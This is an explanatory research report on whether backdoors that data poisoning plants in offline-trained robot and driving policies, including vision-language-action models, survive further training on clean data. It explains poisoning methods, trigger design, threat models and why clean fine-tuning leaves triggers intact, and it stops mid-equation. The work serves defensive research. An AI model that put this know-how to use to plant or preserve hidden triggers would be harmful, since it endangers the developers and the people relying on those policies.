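# Do backdoors in offline-trained policies survive fine-tuning on clean data?

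## What is a backdoored offline policy, and why fine-tune it on clean data?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a robot or program observes. Many policies learn by trial and error. An offline-trained policy learns from a fixed dataset of earlier behaviour and takes no action of its own until training is over, which is useful where practice is slow, costly or dangerous. But because the policy depends on the dataset, someone who alters a small part of the data can leave a backdoor in policies trained on it. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger (some pattern in the observation) and harmful actions, and it stays hidden as long as the trigger is absent.

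A common remedy is to keep training the policy on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, ran the main test of this in offline reinforcement learning and found that the triggered behaviour remained largely intact afterwards. Evidence from robot arms is more mixed. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that training on clean data removed much of one kind of backdoor but left another almost intact.

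### Learning to hop from a fixed dataset

Hopper, a simulated robot used as a standard test, illustrates the basic terms. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, it is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. At each timestep the policy receives a state (also called an observation in the papers) of eleven numbers: the robot's height, the angles of its parts, and how fast the robot and its parts are moving. The policy returns an action of three numbers, the torques at the three joints. The simulator then gives a reward, which is a fixed bonus for staying upright plus an amount for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

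The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a good policy has a high return. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly during training, but researchers usually evaluate policies by their undiscounted return.

Offline training requires records that each hold a state, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state. Most of this research uses *D4RL*, a collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues published in 2020. They made the "medium" Hopper dataset by partly training a policy and recording a million steps of its mediocre hopping. The "medium-expert" dataset contains equal amounts of mediocre and expert hopping, about two million records in all. Gong and colleagues poisoned this dataset.

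Four ways of learning from such records recur in the evidence. The simplest, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to train the policy to match the recorded action in each recorded state. It does not use the rewards, so the result depends heavily on how good the recorded behaviour was.

The other three also learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Offline, Q can be far too high for an action that is missing from the data, a problem that Fujimoto and Gu (2021) call extrapolation error in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The policy then learns to favour that action and, because it never acts during training, never receives the low reward that would correct the estimate.

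Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem by making value estimates deliberately pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a training term that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the dataset. As a result, the policy's estimated value is, in expectation, lower than its true value.

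Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an action outside the dataset. It estimates a value V for each state, weighted towards the better recorded actions. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a constant, so an action counts for more the more Q exceeds V.

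Fujimoto and Gu's method, TD3+BC, adds a cloning term to TD3, an existing trial-and-error algorithm. The policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the action the policy would take, a is the recorded action, and λ sets the balance between seeking value and staying close to the data.

### How poisoned records create a backdoor

None of these methods checks whether a record is true. In the general form of the attack, which Gong and colleagues used and *CS-GBA* (2026) later refined, the attacker starts with an ordinary record. They put the trigger into the state, replace the action with a bad one, and inflate the reward as though the bad action had worked well. In Hopper, the trigger sets three of the state's eleven numbers, all velocity readings, to values well inside their normal range.

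The false record affects the policy differently in each method. Behavioural cloning copies the bad action whenever the trigger is present, and the inflated reward has no effect on it. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted backdoors through demonstrations that contained no rewards. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, found that altering the reward made almost no difference in models that treat control as sequence prediction, because they also learn by reproducing recorded actions.

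In the value-based methods, the reward raises Q for the bad action in triggered states. With IQL, a higher Q gives the bad action a larger weight when the policy clones the data, and with TD3+BC, the value term and the cloning term both pull the policy towards the bad action. CQL's pessimism helps little here, because it guards against actions that are missing from the dataset, and the bad actions are in it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, as in the main BAFFLE experiments, they make up some 200,000 of the two million Hopper records.

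The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker has altered. The network still learns ordinary hopping from the unaltered records, and it can learn both behaviours because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of state. A higher rate strengthens the backdoor but leaves fewer unaltered records to learn from. Gong and colleagues chose 10% because ordinary performance suffered at higher rates. *CS-GBA* uses 5%, and *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot policies, uses 4%.

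### Who controls the dataset, and who trains

Before deployment, the attacker in Gong and colleagues' threat model controls only the dataset. A data provider, or the maintainer of a public download, publishes a poisoned file. A developer downloads it in good faith, picks an algorithm, trains the policy and tests it under ordinary conditions, where it does well. The attacker needs no access to the environment and no knowledge of the algorithm. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker is just one of several contributors to a shared dataset and cannot see the training algorithm or the model's parameters.

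Both threat models also assume that the attacker can make the trigger appear after deployment. For a self-driving car, a small sign by the road might be enough. For Hopper, the attacker has to change the sensor readings that reach the policy, which would be much harder outside a simulator. So the Hopper experiments are more useful for measuring what a network has learned than for predicting a likely attack.

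Research on robot arms usually assumes a stronger attacker. The policies studied are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Because training one is expensive, *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that the user outsources training to a company, which can tamper with the data, the loss function and the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a base model until its release and afterwards has no access to the users' data or training.

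This difference in power matters for fine-tuning because an attacker who trains the model can put the backdoor in parts of the network that later training will barely change. If the attacker supplies only data, the developer's training algorithm determines which parts carry the backdoor.

### Why developers fine-tune, and on what

A developer may fine-tune a policy for reasons unrelated to security. Large datasets and models come from elsewhere, and the developer uses a smaller dataset to adapt the resulting policy to a particular robot or job. Zhou and colleagues treat this as the normal way to use a base model.

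The other reason to fine-tune on clean data is to defend against a backdoor. A developer who suspects the original data but does not know what the trigger looks like cannot write corrective records that pair the trigger with good actions. Clean data are often still available, and further training on records that neither demonstrate nor reward the bad action might weaken the link between the trigger and that action, even if the developer never finds the trigger. Gong and colleagues tested fine-tuning because it is both a common way to use a pre-trained model and a common defence against backdoors.

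"Fine-tuning" covers three procedures, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

Fine-tuning can use more data from the same task, such as clean records of hopping for the Hopper policy. Gong and colleagues did this, using clean records that the poisoned policy had not been trained on. The policy already hops well, so fitting the new data requires little change in its ordinary behaviour.

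The clean data can come from a new task. Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in models while training them on LIBERO-90, one part of a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks, and then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations from other parts of the benchmark. A model fine-tuned this way has to learn something it could not do before, so its parameters may change more than they would on data from a task it already knows.

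Kostrikov and colleagues showed that a policy trained with IQL can keep improving through further training in which it acts in the environment. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) tested this as a defence by having a backdoored game-playing agent continue to play against normal opponents, with limited success. An agent that acts creates new states and receives true rewards for its own choices, which a fixed dataset cannot supply. The rest of this report therefore treats this as a different remedy and leaves out the evidence on it. "Clean fine-tuning" means further offline training, on the same task or a new one, using data with no trigger and no altered records.

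Trigger coverage is the share of clean fine-tuning records that pair an observation resembling a triggered one with a correct action. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on 50,000 clean Hopper records, and in 500 of them the three velocity readings happen to be close to the trigger's values and the robot acts correctly. Trigger coverage is then 1%. The figure depends on how close the readings must be to count, so a study that measures trigger coverage has to state its threshold.

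### Measuring the damage and the repair

Clean return is the total reward per episode when no trigger appears. Triggered return is the total reward per episode when the trigger appears on a stated schedule. Both are averages over many episodes (Gong and colleagues used 100). Averaging is necessary because, as Fujimoto and Gu observed, the return of an offline-trained policy can vary widely from one episode to the next.

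Results need to include the trigger schedule because the same number of triggered steps can do very different damage. Gong and colleagues showed the trigger either for single steps at regular intervals or for one unbroken stretch. Their Hopper policy, trained by behavioural cloning, had a clean return of 3,544. The return fell to 1,497 with one triggered step in every 50, or 20 in a full episode, and to 699 with a single stretch of 20 steps. The episode ends early if the robot falls, so there can be fewer triggered steps than the schedule implies. Their fine-tuning test used one triggered step in every 20, and the same policy's return on that schedule was 911 before fine-tuning.

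Returns from different tasks are on different scales, and normalised return puts them on a common one:

normalised return = (return − return of the bad policy) / (return of the best clean policy − return of the bad policy)

Gong and colleagues trained the "bad policy" to minimise its return, and the "best clean policy" is the best they obtained from unpoisoned data. For Hopper, their returns are 252 and 3,559 respectively. The behavioural-cloning policy therefore scores (3,544 − 252) / (3,559 − 252) = 0.995 without the trigger and (911 − 252) / (3,559 − 252) = 0.199 with it. The 80.0% that they report is the relative drop between these two scores.

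D4RL tasks usually use a different scale, which *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as putting a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. A random policy acts at random, whereas the bad policy has learned to fail, so a score of 0 means a different level of performance on each scale. Percentage drops can also be misread, because papers calculate them differently. Wang and colleagues divide the lost return by the clean return, with no bad policy in the formula, and describe the result as matching the BAFFLE metric. But for the policy above, their formula gives 2,633 / 3,544, or 74.3%, whereas Gong and colleagues report 80.0%.

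To judge a repair, the useful quantity is the part of the damage it undoes:

recovered share = (triggered return after fine-tuning − triggered return before) / (clean return − triggered return before)

The clean return here is the poisoned policy's own, measured before fine-tuning. A share of 0 means that fine-tuning restored nothing, 1 means that it restored everything, and a negative share means that the trigger does more harm after fine-tuning than before. Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning raised the same policy's triggered return from 911 to 1,174. The gain is 263 and the original loss was 2,633, so the recovered share is 10%. As a percentage of the triggered return before fine-tuning, the same gain is 29%, or 40% on the normalised scale. When the starting return is very low, a large percentage gain can leave most of the damage in place. The recovered share avoids this problem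 by measuring the gain against the original loss, and it is the same for raw and normalised returns.

Robot-arm studies seldom report returns. They count how often the arm completes its task, and from those counts they compute an attack success rate (ASR). *BadVLA* introduced the version that matters most here, and Zhou and colleagues adopted it:

ASR = min(1, (1 − triggered success of the attacked model / triggered success of the clean model) × (untriggered success of the attacked model / untriggered success of the clean model))

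The first factor is the share of normal success that disappears when the trigger is present. Dividing by the clean model's success with the trigger present corrects for any drop in performance that the trigger object, such as a mug on the table, would cause without a backdoor. The second factor lowers the attack's score if the model has also become worse at its ordinary tasks, since users would notice.

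For example, Zhou and colleagues report results for a model with a BadVLA backdoor after clean fine-tuning. On a set of LIBERO tasks, the attacked model succeeded in 54.0% of trials with the trigger and 92.4% without it, while the clean model succeeded in 96.2% and 96.9%. The ASR is therefore (1 − 54.0/96.2) × (92.4/96.9) = 0.439 × 0.954, or 41.8%. The cap at 1 applies when an attacked model does slightly better than the clean one without the trigger. A model that fails every trial, with or without the trigger, scores 0, so a low ASR does not by itself prove that a backdoor is gone.

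Other papers use the same abbreviation for different quantities. For attacks that only stop a robot from finishing its task, *AttackVLA* uses 1 minus the success rate, which would give 46.0% instead of the 41.8% above. Dai and colleagues measure the share of episodes in which every component of the action at one triggered step is within a set distance of an action the attacker chose in advance. That measure suits a backdoor with a specific target, but the BAFFLE backdoor has no such target because it is meant only to lower the return. Wang and colleagues report the drop in return because, they say, there is no natural "success" to measure.

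A developer who fine-tunes a policy in the hope of removing a backdoor can compute only clean return or, for robot arms, untriggered success. The other performance measures require someone to present the trigger, so only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can compute them.

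## What happened when poisoned offline policies were fine-tuned on clean data?

On three of the four tasks in the main experiment, fine-tuning left the trigger about as harmful as before. On the fourth, a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, it undid about 29% of the damage, considerably more than the published percentage suggests at first. Gong, Yang and colleagues first ran the experiment with four learning algorithms in *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets* (2022), the original version of the BAFFLE paper. The final version, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, extended the test to nine algorithms and found nearly the same figures.

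### The policies and their clean data

The nine algorithms include behavioural cloning, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC. Of the other five, BCQ, BEAR and PLAS-P also keep the policy near the recorded actions, but by other means. AWAC, like IQL, imitates the better recorded actions more strongly. Offline SAC applies a trial-and-error algorithm to a fixed dataset.

Gong and colleagues trained each algorithm on Hopper and three other tasks. Half-Cheetah and Walker2D both simulate a two-legged robot in two dimensions. Half-Cheetah is rewarded for running forward fast and penalized for running backwards, while Walker2D has to walk forward without falling. In Carla-Lane, a driving task, the policy sees a small camera image and has to keep a simulated car in its lane and clear of other vehicles. On Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, as on Hopper, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the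 dataset. In Carla-Lane, the trigger is a white patch that covers less than 1% of the image.

Gong and colleagues poisoned the data by replacing a random 10% of the records with altered versions, and kept the clean originals they had replaced for fine-tuning. This gave them about 200,000 clean records for Hopper, 100,000 each for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and 10,000 for driving.

Every fine-tuning record is therefore the clean version of a poisoned one, which is about as close as clean data can get to the poisoned records without containing the trigger. For example, for a moment when Hopper is about to land, the original training data contained three overwritten velocity readings, a bad action, and a reward higher than three quarters of those in the dataset. The fine-tuning data contained the true velocities, action and reward for the same moment.

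Fine-tuning ran for 50,000 "epochs", a tenth of the original training. An epoch here almost certainly means a single update to the network, which is how D3RLPY, the software library that Gong and colleagues used, usually measures the length of training. It cannot have its normal meaning of one full pass through the data, because the original 500,000 passes through two million Hopper records would have taken about four billion updates at 256 records per update. If epochs are single updates, and again assuming 256 records per update, fine-tuning went through the clean Hopper records about 64 times, the Half-Cheetah and Walker2D records 128 times, and the driving records 1,280 times. The policies therefore had ample exposure to the clean records, although repeated passes are not equivalent to training on new data.

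Gong and colleagues kept all other settings, including the learning rate, the same as in the original training. They measured the return before and after fine-tuning, showing the trigger for one step in every 20.

### How much of the loss came back

Performance with the trigger present changed by an average of +3.4% on Hopper, +8.1% on Half-Cheetah, −0.9% on Walker2D and +1.2% on the driving task across the nine algorithms. Gong and colleagues concluded that the trigger could still activate the backdoors.

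These changes are percentages of the triggered return before fine-tuning. A full repair would have raised that return by about 64% on Hopper but only 28% on Half-Cheetah, where the trigger did less damage, so a rise of 8.1% is not small compared with these figures.

The recovered share follows from the same figures. Let d be the share of normalised clean return that the trigger takes away, and g the relative change that fine-tuning makes in the normalised triggered return. Before fine-tuning, the policy keeps 1 − d of its clean return when the trigger appears. Fine-tuning adds g(1 − d) to that, so:

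recovered share = g(1 − d) / d

On Half-Cheetah, the trigger reduced the nine policies' return by an average of 21.9% before fine-tuning. With the clean return set at 100, the triggered return was 78.1. Fine-tuning raised it by 8.1%, or 6.3 points, which recovered 29% of the loss. On Hopper, the trigger reduced the return by an average of 39.2%, to 60.8. Fine-tuning raised it by 3.4%, or 2.1 points, which recovered 5% of the loss.

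| Task | Clean records | Average loss to the trigger before fine-tuning | Change in triggered performance | Approximate recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200,000 | 39.2% | +3.4% | 5% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100,000 | 21.9% | +8.1% | 29% |
| Walker2D | 100,000 | 30.9% | −0.9% | −2% |
| Driving | 10,000 | about 18% | +1.2% | about 6% |

The loss for each of the three robots is the average of the drops that Gong and colleagues list for each algorithm. Their average loss over all four tasks is 27.4%. Multiplying that by four gives 109.6, and subtracting the three robot losses leaves 17.6% for driving.

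All four recovered shares are approximate because they are calculated from averages, and the same percentage gain can recover very different shares of the loss. On Hopper, the trigger removed 80.0% of the behavioural-cloning policy's clean return but only 9.0% of the AWAC policy's. A 3.4% gain in triggered return would therefore restore less than 1% of the cloning policy's loss but 34% of AWAC's. If every algorithm had gained exactly 3.4%, the nine separate recovered shares would average about 9%, not the 5% calculated from averages. The same check on Half-Cheetah gives about 30%, almost the same as the original estimate, because the losses there all lie between 13.5% and 28.4%.

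The units are also somewhat uncertain. Gong and colleagues describe the changes as relative, and their formula for comparing two returns divides by the starting value. If they instead meant percentage points of clean return, the recovered share would be 9% on Hopper, 37% on Half-Cheetah, −3% on Walker2D and 7% on driving. Half-Cheetah is an outlier under either interpretation.

### Which changes are larger than the noise?

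The paper reports no margin of error for the average changes, but its other results suggest how much the returns vary. The AWAC policy on Hopper had a lower return when the trigger appeared every 50 steps (1,477) than when it appeared every 20 (1,950), although the rarer trigger would be expected to do less harm. The CQL policy had a higher return when the trigger appeared for five steps in a row (3,321) than its clean return (3,075). The timing of the trigger may explain some of this, but differences of several hundred points in the wrong direction suggest a lot of noise.

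Averaging over nine policies reduces random variation to about a third, which would still leave roughly 100 points or more. The average gain on Hopper was only about 50 points, so it is compatible with no recovery. The even smaller changes on Walker2D and the driving task probably are too.

The Half-Cheetah gain is harder to dismiss as noise. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues added small random errors to the trigger. On Half-Cheetah, this changed any single algorithm's return by at most 3.7 percentage points of clean return, compared with changes from −13.9 to +18.8 on Walker2D. Fine-tuning raised the Half-Cheetah average by 6.3 points, more than any of the single-algorithm changes there. The comparison is rough, since fine-tuning alters the network and so adds variation of its own, but it suggests the improvement is real.

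Offline SAC could have distorted the Half-Cheetah average. Its triggered return of −318 and its drop of 24.3% imply a clean return of about −300, barely above the −374 of the policy trained to fail, so it had hardly learned to run. Because its starting value is so close to zero on the normalised scale, a small gain becomes a large percentage. A rise of 37 points in its return would count as 66% and, on its own, add 7 percentage points to an average over nine algorithms.

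The original version of the paper makes this explanation unlikely. It covered only behavioural cloning, BCQ, BEAR and CQL, and the average gain on Half-Cheetah was 7.9%. If both published figures are simple averages and the results for those four algorithms did not change between versions, the five algorithms added later gained about 8.3% on average. The two versions also have similar averages on the other tasks, where the original changes were +3.7% on Hopper, −0.5% on Walker2D and +0.4% on driving. Whether a policy recovered seems to have depended more on the task than on the algorithm. However, Gong and colleagues present the results for single algorithms only in a chart, so the averages could hide one policy that improved and another that got worse.

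Half-Cheetah may differ from the other robots because its episodes always run for the full 1,000 steps, whereas a Hopper or Walker2D episode ends when the robot falls. If fine-tuning makes the triggered action slightly less bad, Half-Cheetah loses slightly less speed and its return rises a little. On Hopper, the slightly better action may still knock the robot over and end the episode. Five triggered steps in a row cut the behavioural-cloning policy's return on Hopper from 3,544 to 1,050.

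If that explanation is right, fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor by a similar amount on all three robots, and only the Half-Cheetah returns were sensitive enough to show it. Comparing the triggered actions before and after fine-tuning with the bad actions in the poisoned records would test this. Return measures the backdoor's consequences, which matter to users, but it is a poor gauge of how strongly the network still links the trigger to the bad action.

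### How much harm does the trigger do without a backdoor?

Overwriting three velocity readings might lower the return of any policy, even one without a backdoor. Gong and colleagues therefore showed the same triggers, again for one step in every 20, to policies they had trained on unpoisoned data. These clean policies lost 3.3% of their return on average (4.0% on the robot tasks and 1.3% on the driving task), compared with 27.4% for the poisoned policies. Most of the harm therefore comes from what the poisoned policies learned.

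This control also puts an upper limit on the recovered share. The poisoned robot policies lost 30.7% on average. If fine-tuning had removed the backdoors entirely, the false readings would presumably still have caused about 4 points of that loss, so a perfect repair would have recovered around 87% of it. Excluding those 4 points, fine-tuning recovered about 35% of the loss due to the backdoor on Half-Cheetah and 6% on Hopper.

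The experiment lacks a second control, in which clean policies receive the same extra training. Gong and colleagues also do not report the fine-tuned policies' return without the trigger. Without either, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning weakened the backdoor or improved the policies overall. Suppose the extra training had raised the Half-Cheetah policies' return without the trigger by 5%, while the trigger still removed 21.9% of that return. Their return with the trigger would also have risen by 5%, and more than half of the reported gain would have been unrelated to the backdoor.

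Fine-tuning probably could not have improved the policies' clean performance much. Poisoning had lowered it by only 0.3% on Half-Cheetah, and the fine-tuning records came from the same mediocre running as the rest of the dataset. Measuring clean return after fine-tuning would have tested this inference and shown whether the partial repair made clean performance worse.

### How far does the result reach?

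Gong and colleagues tested only one amount of clean data per task, with one clean record for each poisoned record. For Hopper, this was equivalent to at least 200 full episodes, which may be more trustworthy data than a developer who suspects a public dataset has. The experiment cannot show whether ten times as much clean data would have worked better, or whether a tenth would have worked just as well on Half-Cheetah. Comparing the tasks does not answer this either, because although Hopper had twice as many clean records as Half-Cheetah and recovered far less, the two also differ in the robot, the quality of the recorded behaviour and the damage the trigger does.

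Gong and colleagues also kept the length of training and the learning rate fixed. They had a good reason, since they wanted their policies to match published results for the same algorithms, and they point out that offline reinforcement learning is sensitive to such choices. But the fine-tuning result may also depend strongly on these settings, and the published figures cover only one value of each. A higher learning rate moves the network further from its starting point and might have disturbed the backdoor more, perhaps at the expense of ordinary performance.

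The kind of data used for fine-tuning also limits the result. The records were a random sample of the dataset the policy had learned from, so they added no new behaviour and no new region of the task. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a backdoor survives when a developer teaches a poisoned policy something new.

They did not report trigger coverage, which need not have been zero on the robot tasks. Because the trigger uses median values, some clean records must lie close to it on any one velocity reading. How many lie close on all three at once depends on how the readings vary together. But in the driving task, ordinary camera images are unlikely to contain the white patch in the right corner by chance. Nevertheless, the driving and Hopper policies recovered by about the same amount, almost nothing.

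The test also didn't include the most damaging way of showing the trigger. When Gong and colleagues showed it for 20 steps in a row, the average loss rose to 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on Half-Cheetah and 64.7% on Walker2D. Slightly weakening the backdoor could help a policy get through one bad step in 20 without helping it get through 20 in a row. The 29% figure for Half-Cheetah therefore applies only to brief, scattered triggers.

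The IEEE symposium reviewers' concerns included the missing evaluation against up-to-date defences. In response, Gong and colleagues added a defence that cleans the observations before the policy receives them. It raised the behavioural-cloning policy's triggered return on Hopper from 911 to 1,502, a recovered share of 22%. Since triggered return on Hopper can rise noticeably when a defence partly works, an insensitive measure cannot fully explain the near-zero average for fine-tuning.

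### A more favourable result with Decision Transformers

Later researchers have built on the BAFFLE attack more often than they have repeated the fine-tuning test. *CS-GBA*, a 2026 refinement of the attack, reports no fine-tuning on clean data. The closest to a second test comes from Dai and colleagues, whose result seems at first to contradict the original. They tried five defences against their own backdoor, TrojanTO, and found fine-tuning the most effective. The other four, which they describe as largely ineffective, were removing some of the network's weights, cleaning the observations, and two methods of detecting poisoned inputs from the network's internal activity.

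Dai and colleagues studied the Decision Transformer and two related models. A Decision Transformer in effect does behavioural cloning, predicting the next action from a short history of states and actions and the total reward it should still collect.

A BAFFLE backdoor forms while the policy is learning its task, from poisoned records that are in the dataset from the start. A TrojanTO attacker instead takes a finished model and trains it a little further, using a number of trajectories equal to about 0.3% of the dataset. The attacker also adjusts the trigger to suit the model, whereas BAFFLE's trigger stays fixed. Across three models and six tasks, TrojanTO produced the attacker's chosen action in 71.9% of trials on average, and the models kept 91.4% of their original clean return.

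Clean fine-tuning may work better against a backdoor of this kind because the model had a complete policy without the backdoor shortly before the attack, and further clean training may move it back toward that policy. A BAFFLE policy has no such earlier state to return to. But Dai and colleagues did not compare early and late backdoors in the same model, so the timing of the attack is only one of several possible explanations.

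Their ASR may matter just as much, because it requires every component of the triggered action to be close to the attacker's target. For example, a backdoor in a Hopper policy might set all three torques to the maximum. If fine-tuning shifts only one torque too far from the target, the trial counts as a failure for the attacker, although the robot may still fall over. ASR could therefore drop close to zero while the triggered return stayed low.

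Other results from Dai and colleagues show how demanding this measure is. Their attack on Walker2D succeeded in 99.3% of trials when they set every component of the target to its upper limit, but in only 11.0% when they set every component to zero, the middle of the range. The models with the zero target may well have responded to the trigger, but not precisely enough to count. Errors in the trigger had a milder effect. Randomly scaling its values up or down by as much as 10% lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 77.7% on Walker2D and left it at 100% on Half-Cheetah.

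Return can thus understate a repair, while ASR can overstate it. Return can stay low even when the triggered action has moved most of the way back to normal, because the remaining error still causes a fall. ASR can drop sharply when the action has hardly changed. Gong and colleagues might have found a sizeable effect of fine-tuning had they used ASR, the stricter measure of the attack, and Dai and colleagues might have found a smaller one had they measured triggered return. "Most effective" is also only a ranking, so a defence can come first against four that largely failed without removing the backdoor.

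The ranking of defences differs between the studies. Dai and colleagues found observation cleaning largely ineffective. Gong and colleagues added a test of the same defence for their reviewers, and on Hopper it did more against BAFFLE than fine-tuning had. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that works on one kind of backdoor will work on another.

Dai and colleagues nearly ran an experiment that would explain the disagreement. For comparison with TrojanTO, they planted BAFFLE-style backdoors in the same sequence models, poisoning 10% of the data, and the backdoors produced the attacker's chosen action in 36.9% of trials. But they report their defence tests only as tests of TrojanTO. Fine-tuning both sets of models on the same clean data would show whether the attack or the type of model is responsible, if the researchers measured triggered return as well as ASR.

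Applying the BAFFLE test to a Decision Transformer would require a different trigger schedule, because the model keeps a triggered state in its history for a number of steps. Dai and colleagues built a variant of their backdoor that used this memory to repeat the bad action for up to 15 steps after a single trigger. If the trigger appeared every 20 steps, as it does in the BAFFLE test, such a model would have a trigger in its recent history most of the time, and its triggered return would not be comparable with that of a policy that sees only the current state.

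## Why can clean data leave the response to a trigger in place?

Fine-tuning changes a policy only by correcting its errors on the fine-tuning records. Clean records contain no trigger, so any change in the policy's response to a trigger is a side effect of training on other states. This side effect can be close to zero, which would explain why the backdoors Gong and colleagues tested did about as much harm after fine-tuning as before on three of their four tasks. It can also be large, because networks often lose abilities that new training does not use.

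### One training step, measured at a triggered state

Take a policy that learns by behavioural cloning and whose action is a single number. Let f(s) be its action in state s, and let the clean dataset hold n records with states sᵢ and actions aᵢ. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = (1/2n) Σ (f(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

A triggered state s* does not appear in this sum, so the loss is the same whether the policy acts correctly at s* or makes the robot fall over.

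One step of gradient descent moves the network's parameters θ by

change in θ = −(η/n) Σ (f(sᵢ) − aᵢ) ∇f(sᵢ)

where η is the step size and ∇f(sᵢ) lists how sensitive the output at sᵢ is to each parameter. For a small step, the output at s* changes by the sum of these parameter changes, each multiplied by the sensitivity of f(s*) to that parameter:

change in f(s*) ≈ −(η/n) Σ K(s*, sᵢ) × (f(sᵢ) − aᵢ), with K(s*, sᵢ) = ∇f(s*) · ∇f(sᵢ)

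K, known as the neural tangent kernel, is large when the outputs at two states depend on the same parameters in the same way. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derived the same expression for value functions, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version for language models that it credits to Ren and Sutherland.

Each term is a product of K and an error, so the change at s* vanishes if either is close to zero.

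The errors are small when the policy already fits the clean data. It probably did in the BAFFLE test, because the fine-tuning records came from the same source as the unaltered 90% of the training data. Some error always remains, because the recorded robots sometimes acted differently in similar states. But a policy that has learned the average action errs about equally in both directions, so the errors' contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

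K is small when triggered and clean states activate few of the same units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero and passes on no gradient unless its input exceeds a threshold. If only the trigger pushes a unit's input over the threshold, clean records cannot change the weights that feed it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains that image classifiers kept their backdoors because the units responsible were dormant on clean images, so gradient descent did not change their weights.

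### A policy with two weights

A linear policy shows both effects:

f = wx + bz

Here x is an ordinary sensor reading, and z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The correct action depends only on x. Poisoning has left w at its correct value but set b to 1, so the trigger shifts every action by 1.

The gradient for b is the error multiplied by z, and z is 0 on every clean record, so fine-tuning never changes b, however many clean records the developer uses. If w were slightly wrong, fine-tuning would correct it and triggered actions would improve a little, but the shift of 1 would remain.

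Now suppose that a share q of the clean records, called the trigger coverage, has z = 1 and the correct action. The error on each of these records is b, so the average gradient for b is qb, and each step multiplies b by (1 − ηq). If x averages zero over these records, their errors do not change w.

With a step size of 0.0003 and 1% coverage, each step removes three millionths of b, so halving b takes about 231,000 steps. After 50,000 steps, the length of the BAFFLE fine-tuning, 86% of b remains. With the same number of steps, 98.5% would remain at 0.1% coverage and 22% at 10%.

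The number of clean records does not appear in this calculation, so ten times as many records with the same coverage would shrink b no faster. A larger dataset helps only because a small one may contain no record that looks triggered. At 0.1% coverage, a sample of 100 records has a 90% chance of containing none.

In BAFFLE's robot experiments, about 200 of the 200,000 clean Hopper records would resemble the trigger if its three velocity readings varied independently. This rough estimate counts a record as similar when each reading is among the 10% of values nearest its median, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of records would qualify. The joints of a moving robot do not vary independently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

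Such near misses probably matter, because the backdoor responds to more than the exact trigger. When Gong and colleagues added small random errors to the trigger, the average harm over the four tasks changed by only 0.6 percentage points. Clean records near the trigger conflict with the backdoor. Under the same assumptions, poisoned records outnumbered these clean records by about 100 to 1 during the original training, but the fine-tuning data contains no poisoned records.

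This is less likely with other triggers, such as the white patch in the driving task. *CS-GBA* deliberately keeps coverage low by using a trigger that leaves each reading within its normal range but combines the readings in a way that seldom occurs in clean data. Checking each reading separately would suggest good coverage where there is almost none.

### What weight decay, Adam and deep networks change

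Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the two-weight policy, a decay of strength λ multiplies b by (1 − η(q + λ)) per step, so b shrinks even without coverage. The clean data keep w close to its correct value, but nothing counteracts the decay of b. But at λ = 0.0001 and the same step size, halving b takes 23 million steps.

These step counts assume plain gradient descent. Most deep-learning software uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so a parameter with small gradients still moves. Without coverage or weight decay, Adam makes no difference, because the gradient for b is exactly zero. With 1% coverage and batches of 256 records, Adam would halve b in a little over 2,000 steps instead of 231,000, and with 0.01% coverage it would take about 11,000.

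With Adam, two developers who report the same weight decay could also get very different results, depending on how their software applies it. If the software adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, b halves in about 2,000 steps, almost regardless of how weak the decay is. If the software applies the decay separately, halving still takes 23 million steps at λ = 0.0001.

Adam would have less of an advantage in a real network. Each parameter affects the output for many states, and random errors on ordinary records account for most of the typical size of its gradient. Adam would therefore scale down the rare corrections along with the noise.

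Deep networks also have no ready-made input z that marks the trigger. They have to construct one from the state, and Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a small model of how this happens. Their classifier adds one squared term to a linear function:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

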